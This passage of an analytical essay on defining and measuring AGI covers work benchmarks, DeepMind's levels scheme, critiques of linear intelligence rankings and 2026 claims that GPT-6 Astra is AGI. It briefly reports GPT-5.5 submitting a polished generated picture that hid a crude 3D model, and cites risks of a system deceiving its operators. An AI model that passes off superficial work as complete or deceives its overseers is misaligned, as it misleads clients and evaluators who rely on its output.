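Two tests come closer to meeting Principle 5. *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) uses tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created from their own work. The tasks span 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of them.

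| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, devised by professionals | 240, taken from real freelance jobs |
| Typical work | Research, writing and office documents | Design, video, audio, 3D models and architecture |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What the score counts | Share of tasks where experts rate the AI's work equal to or better than a professional's | Share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it |
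| Best score at launch | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.5%, Manus |
| Best score in 2026 | 84.9%, GPT-5.5 (April) | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 (July) |

The 2026 scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* and Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Both predate GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's launch results for Astra include no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ran Astra on its own adaptation of GDPval and rated it somewhat below GPT-5.6 Sol, which Astra had easily beaten on ARC-AGI-3, though Astra took about half as many steps per task.

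GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval tasks but completed only 6.3% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects to the required standard. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared the two tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* for the research group Epoch AI. Their most convincing explanation for the gap is that the tests cover different kinds of work. GDPval consists mostly of text and office files. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, so it leans towards multimedia work, which models are generally worse at.

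Brand and Burnham also offer the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index as an explanation, but the Center for AI Safety later found that models' success rates were no lower on projects that take humans longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

The test set-up explains part of the low scores, as it did with ARC-AGI-3. The first models to attempt the Remote Labor Index had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise drafts. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better conditions as well as better models, and the 2.5% probably understated what the 2025 systems could do.

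Realistic grading also matters. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. It submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model was crude, which a judge could notice only by opening it. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share human judges passed.

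Both tests support Principle 4, since they measure the ability to do paid work without putting anyone out of a job. They also partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about imitating real work. In each test, the system gets one complete set of instructions and hands in one result. It never has to find out what a client wants, respond to feedback or fit its work to a company's other plans. Scale Labs' results page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, confirms that the designers of that test left out jobs that need direct contact with clients, such as tutoring. Brand and Burnham expect even systems with top scores mainly to change how people work, with more time spent delegating and checking, rather than replace whole jobs. Neither test covers unpaid work such as looking after a relative, which Principle 5 would also count.

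## Rating breadth and skill by levels instead of a single threshold

Even with good tests of every kind of work, paid and unpaid, a laboratory would still have to combine hundreds of results into one overall rating. Under Principle 2, that rating has to reflect both how many tasks a system can do and how well it does them, and under Principle 6, it should be a level on a scale rather than a yes or no.

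### Why breadth needs a standard of skill

Morris and colleagues require performance as well as generality because a system can attempt many tasks without being dependable at them. Their example is a language model that can write code and do mathematics but isn't reliably correct. They define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard, so how general a system is depends on that standard. A chatbot that answers every legal question but gets a third of them wrong would count as covering law only if the standard were loose.

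Agüera y Arcas still thinks breadth is enough for AGI. In an interview for Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), he said that AGI arrived when machines gained language. He argues that a model has to learn a lot about the world to predict text well, and that people can then ask it to do an open-ended set of things. Musser treats the level of intelligence as a second dimension, independent of generality. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

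The DeepMind group could accept that description, since its own grid also rates breadth and skill separately. The dispute is over whether the word "AGI" should also imply a minimum level of skill. Including a minimum makes the term more useful to an employer or a regulator, because a system that is broad but often wrong can't take over much work.

### How many tasks are enough

A system's overall rating is the highest level it reaches on enough of the tasks, so a few superb or poor results don't change it.

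The rule doesn't specify how many tasks are enough. Morris and colleagues define the levels by requiring a system to meet the standard on "most" tasks. When they discuss testing, they first say that passing "the majority" of a benchmark is enough for practical purposes, then that the share will be "a very high percentage". They mention 90% only as an example of the kind of rule they hesitate to set.

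The same system can be rated two levels higher or lower depending on the share of tasks it must perform at a given level. On a hypothetical test of 20 tasks, suppose a system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 14 and does about as well as an unskilled person on the other six. It is a Competent AGI under a majority rule, which requires 11 tasks, but only an Emerging AGI under a 90% rule, which requires 18. If it also reached the 90th percentile on 11 of those 14 tasks, the majority rule would make it an Expert AGI, while the 90% rule would still rate it as Emerging.

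As a shortcut, the group also suggests showing that a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Taken literally, this conflicts with both shares, because a system that passed 19 of the 20 tasks would qualify under either one but be ruled out by its single failure. The shortcut fits the rest of the scheme only if the tester has to find enough failures to bring the system below the required share.

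"Competent" is also a higher standard than it sounds, because the comparison group changes with the task. The system has to match the median lawyer at drafting contracts, the median translator at translating Portuguese and the median chemist at planning a synthesis. No single person can do that across most fields, so a Competent AGI would have a broader range of skills than any human.

The missing number matters even for tasks that everyone can do. Suppose each person has an even chance of being in the top half on each of 20 everyday tasks, and that how well they do on one doesn't affect their chances on the others. About 41% of people would then be in the top half on at least 11 tasks, but only about 1 in 5,000 would be on at least 18. In reality, people who do well on one task tend to do well on others, so more people would reach 18, but most still wouldn't.

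### Degrees of generality

DeepMind's grid has six grades of performance but only two of breadth, narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) call the grid a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees. They think forecasters need to know the generality of an AI agent, a system that pursues goals with limited outside control. They propose five grades of generality, plus a zero for systems that can't do any task.

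| Grade | What the agent can do | Systems they place there |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, without transferring the skill even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's driverless car |
| G.3 | Work across domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Work across the majority of human cognitive domains | None of their four examples |
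| G.5 | Do all human cognitive tasks | None of their four examples |

The objection is fair, since "Levels of AGI" itself defines generality as a range, which can be wider or narrower. The five grades separate a Go program from a driverless car, which the paper's grid puts in the same column. They also separate "the majority" of domains from all of them, a distinction the paper leaves unclear.

But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't say how well an agent must do to "master" a task or operate "successfully" in a domain. Their scale therefore brings back the problem that Principle 2 was meant to solve, and a tester would still have to combine it with a standard of performance. Reporting that a system reaches the 50th percentile on 14 of 20 listed tasks would cover both breadth and skill, and would be more informative than either set of labels.

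### The analogy with self-driving cars

In support of Principle 6, Morris and colleagues argue that a standard set of levels helped people discuss policy and progress on self-driving cars clearly, and that levels could do the same for AGI. The car levels, which run from 0 to 5, come from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

These levels describe how the driver and the car divide the work. At Level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver has to stay engaged. At Level 3 the car handles everything in certain conditions, with the driver ready to take over. At Level 4 it needs no help within set conditions, and at Level 5 it needs no help anywhere. SAE International (2021) lists clarifying the human driver's role first among the scale's purposes.

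The AGI levels grade skill instead, and a more skilled system doesn't always have a higher car level. A shuttle that drives itself clumsily around one business park could be at Level 4 on the car scale, while an excellent system that still needs an attentive driver is at Level 2. A second scale in the DeepMind paper grades autonomy and is closer to the car levels. It runs from no AI through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as an independent agent. The group stresses that greater ability makes higher autonomy possible but doesn't require it, so people could choose to use a very capable system only as a tool. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also adapt the car levels to grade autonomy, and they grade generality separately.

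The analogy still supports the modest claim that shared names for stages make discussion easier. But drivers can also tell from a car's level what they need to do, and an AGI level alone provides no such guidance. Morris and colleagues hope to fill this gap by attaching tests and risks to each level. They expect Expert AGI to make fewer plain mistakes but to displace more workers, and they associate the most extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators, with the two highest levels. They admit that this analysis is incomplete. They also warn that the order in which a system gains skills, which an overall level would not show, could matter, for example if it became strong at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

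### Rival definitions on one scale

The DeepMind group says levels also allow many definitions of AGI to coexist. Someone who thinks AGI arrived in 2023 and someone who thinks it hadn't could agree that the chatbots of that year were Emerging and not Competent, and disagree only about which level counts as AGI.

Using levels to compare definitions works when they require different amounts of the same thing, but fails when they measure different things. Chollet's definition, for instance, concerns how efficiently a system learns, so no percentile of task performance corresponds to it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares DeepMind's levels with Chollet's definition and with one based on human psychological testing, and concludes that they are "three quantities" rather than "three estimates of one quantity."

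Aguilera Briones, a postdoctoral researcher in Mexico, then assessed under several kinds of definition the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Doing better than people on tasks | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence that systems can do so broadly |
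| Position on DeepMind's levels | Emerging, so below Competent AGI |
| Matching a well-educated adult across the full range of cognitive abilities | No, because of serious weaknesses such as long-term memory |
| Learning new skills efficiently | No, because the best 2025 competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles |
| Nothing, because a single definition is neither possible nor desirable | None |

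These verdicts don't measure today's systems, because they rest on sources from 2024 and 2025, and the "Emerging" rating repeats DeepMind's judgement of the chatbots of 2023. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since weakened the case for a "no" based on learning. Aguilera Briones also wrote the claim, chose and grouped the definitions, and did all the scoring alone, and acknowledges that others would need to repeat the exercise. The main finding doesn't depend much on exact scores, though, because a test of memory and a test of office work can plainly produce different results for the same system.

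Aguilera Briones also scored the definitions on how well they could settle a public dispute. DeepMind's levels scored well for making breadth explicit and stating the role of autonomy, but got only partial marks for having a usable test, specifying the comparison group and staying stable over time. The weakness in testing is the hardest to work around, because people who agree on a scale can still disagree about where a system belongs on it.

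### Whether intelligence fits on a line

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that anyone can rank intelligence in this way without being arbitrary. They argue against the "linear model", which places all intelligent beings on one line from less to more intelligent. They imagine someone listing every type of task, weighting each one and combining a system's results into a single score. Another choice of weights would be about as plausible but would give a very different score.

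One reply is that the right weights are those that track general intelligence. This assumes that general intelligence is a real quantity, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt. Even if skill at puzzles correlates with wider abilities in people, it need not do so in machines. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and prone to errors that few people would make.

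Their criticism extends beyond DeepMind's levels to a way of thinking they find in the writers Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil, and in a 2025 DeepMind statement about AGI. They would give up the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence altogether. They see no sharp break between narrow and general, since every intelligence is narrow in some ways.

The levels scheme avoids part of this criticism. It has two dimensions, so it doesn't have to rank a chess program against a chatbot. It also allows uneven profiles, and Morris and colleagues recommend that the documentation for a new model describe its mixture of levels. But the general column still reduces many abilities to one label. Suppose that, on a test of ten tasks, system A beats every human on five and matches an unskilled person on the rest, while system B reaches the skilled median on six and matches an unskilled person on the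 other four. Under a majority rule, which is itself a choice to weight every task equally, B is a Competent AGI and A is only Emerging, though many people would call A more capable.

If one system does at least as well as another on every task, it ranks at least as high under any choice of weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Their argument applies to mixed profiles like those of A and B, which is the kind they expect AI to have. For such systems, the task-by-task results are more informative than the level.

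They also give a reason to distrust quick tests that look for tasks a system fails. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle makes an error no human would, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that they lack general intelligence. A strange failure reveals one blind spot, and a tester would have to find many to show that a system lacks breadth.

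### Plans and forecasts that use levels

DeepMind has used the scale in its own safety planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the company could prevent AGI from causing severe harm. It plans for Exceptional AGI (Level 4) and leaves superintelligence to later research. This division relies on the assumption that general abilities won't suddenly leap ahead while computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that is right, researchers can prepare for the next few stages and learn more before they face later ones. A single threshold would help them less in deciding what to prepare for first.

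The level sets the scope of the plan but doesn't trigger the safeguards. Shah and colleagues say that the risks don't begin at any single level, because different harms require different abilities. DeepMind instead tests for particular dangerous abilities and adds protections when it finds them. The plan also doesn't specify what share of tasks is required, saying only that Exceptional AGI reaches the 99th percentile on "a wide range" of non-physical tasks.

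Legg, a co-author of both the levels paper and the safety plan, uses a simpler scale for his forecasts. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes "minimal AGI" as able to do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence goes further still. Legg put the odds of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years later.

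These forecasts are for Minimal AGI, not Competent AGI, although the levels paper places Legg's older definition at the Competent level. Minimal AGI has to do what most people can do, while Competent AGI has to match people who are skilled at each task. A system could reach Minimal AGI years before Competent AGI.

### The arrival claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Three days later, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said that personally he thought "we're there". AGI Society (2026) points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* that neither man named a definition, test or threshold. Both had a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI had trained Astra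 on Nvidia's chips. Huang had made the same declaration once before that year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026).

People who name the same level may not mean the same thing by it. The consultancy Forrester called Astra "competent AGI" in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, but it was using its own four-stage scheme. In that scheme, competent AGI works within a specific domain under close supervision, which would put it nearer to DeepMind's narrow column.

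To meet Principle 6, Huang and Brockman would have to say which level they meant and whose scale they were using. To meet Principle 2, they would need a list of cognitive tasks, the share that Astra had to pass, and a comparison with skilled adults on each task. The list would have to include learning new skills and recognising when to ask for help, along with realistic tasks that people value. They wouldn't have to show that Astra understands anything, or that any firm has replaced its staff with it.

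Marcus, who criticised Huang for offering "no evidence and no definitions", had earlier proposed a specific test with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They listed ten tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Ten tasks are too few to represent all cognitive work, but anyone can check whether a system has passed eight of them.

AGI Society lists Astra's results, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. These scores don't translate directly into levels because they don't show what percentage of skilled people Astra outperforms. A score of 72.6% might be far above the median professional's or below it. ARC Prize's comparison with people fits Principle 2 better. Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, but this covers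 only one kind of task, and ARC Prize warns that mastering the test doesn't prove AGI.

The results behind a rating also have to come from one system. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had converted it into a form that a computer could check. Only that conversion counts towards Astra's rating, because the discovery is evidence about the internal model.
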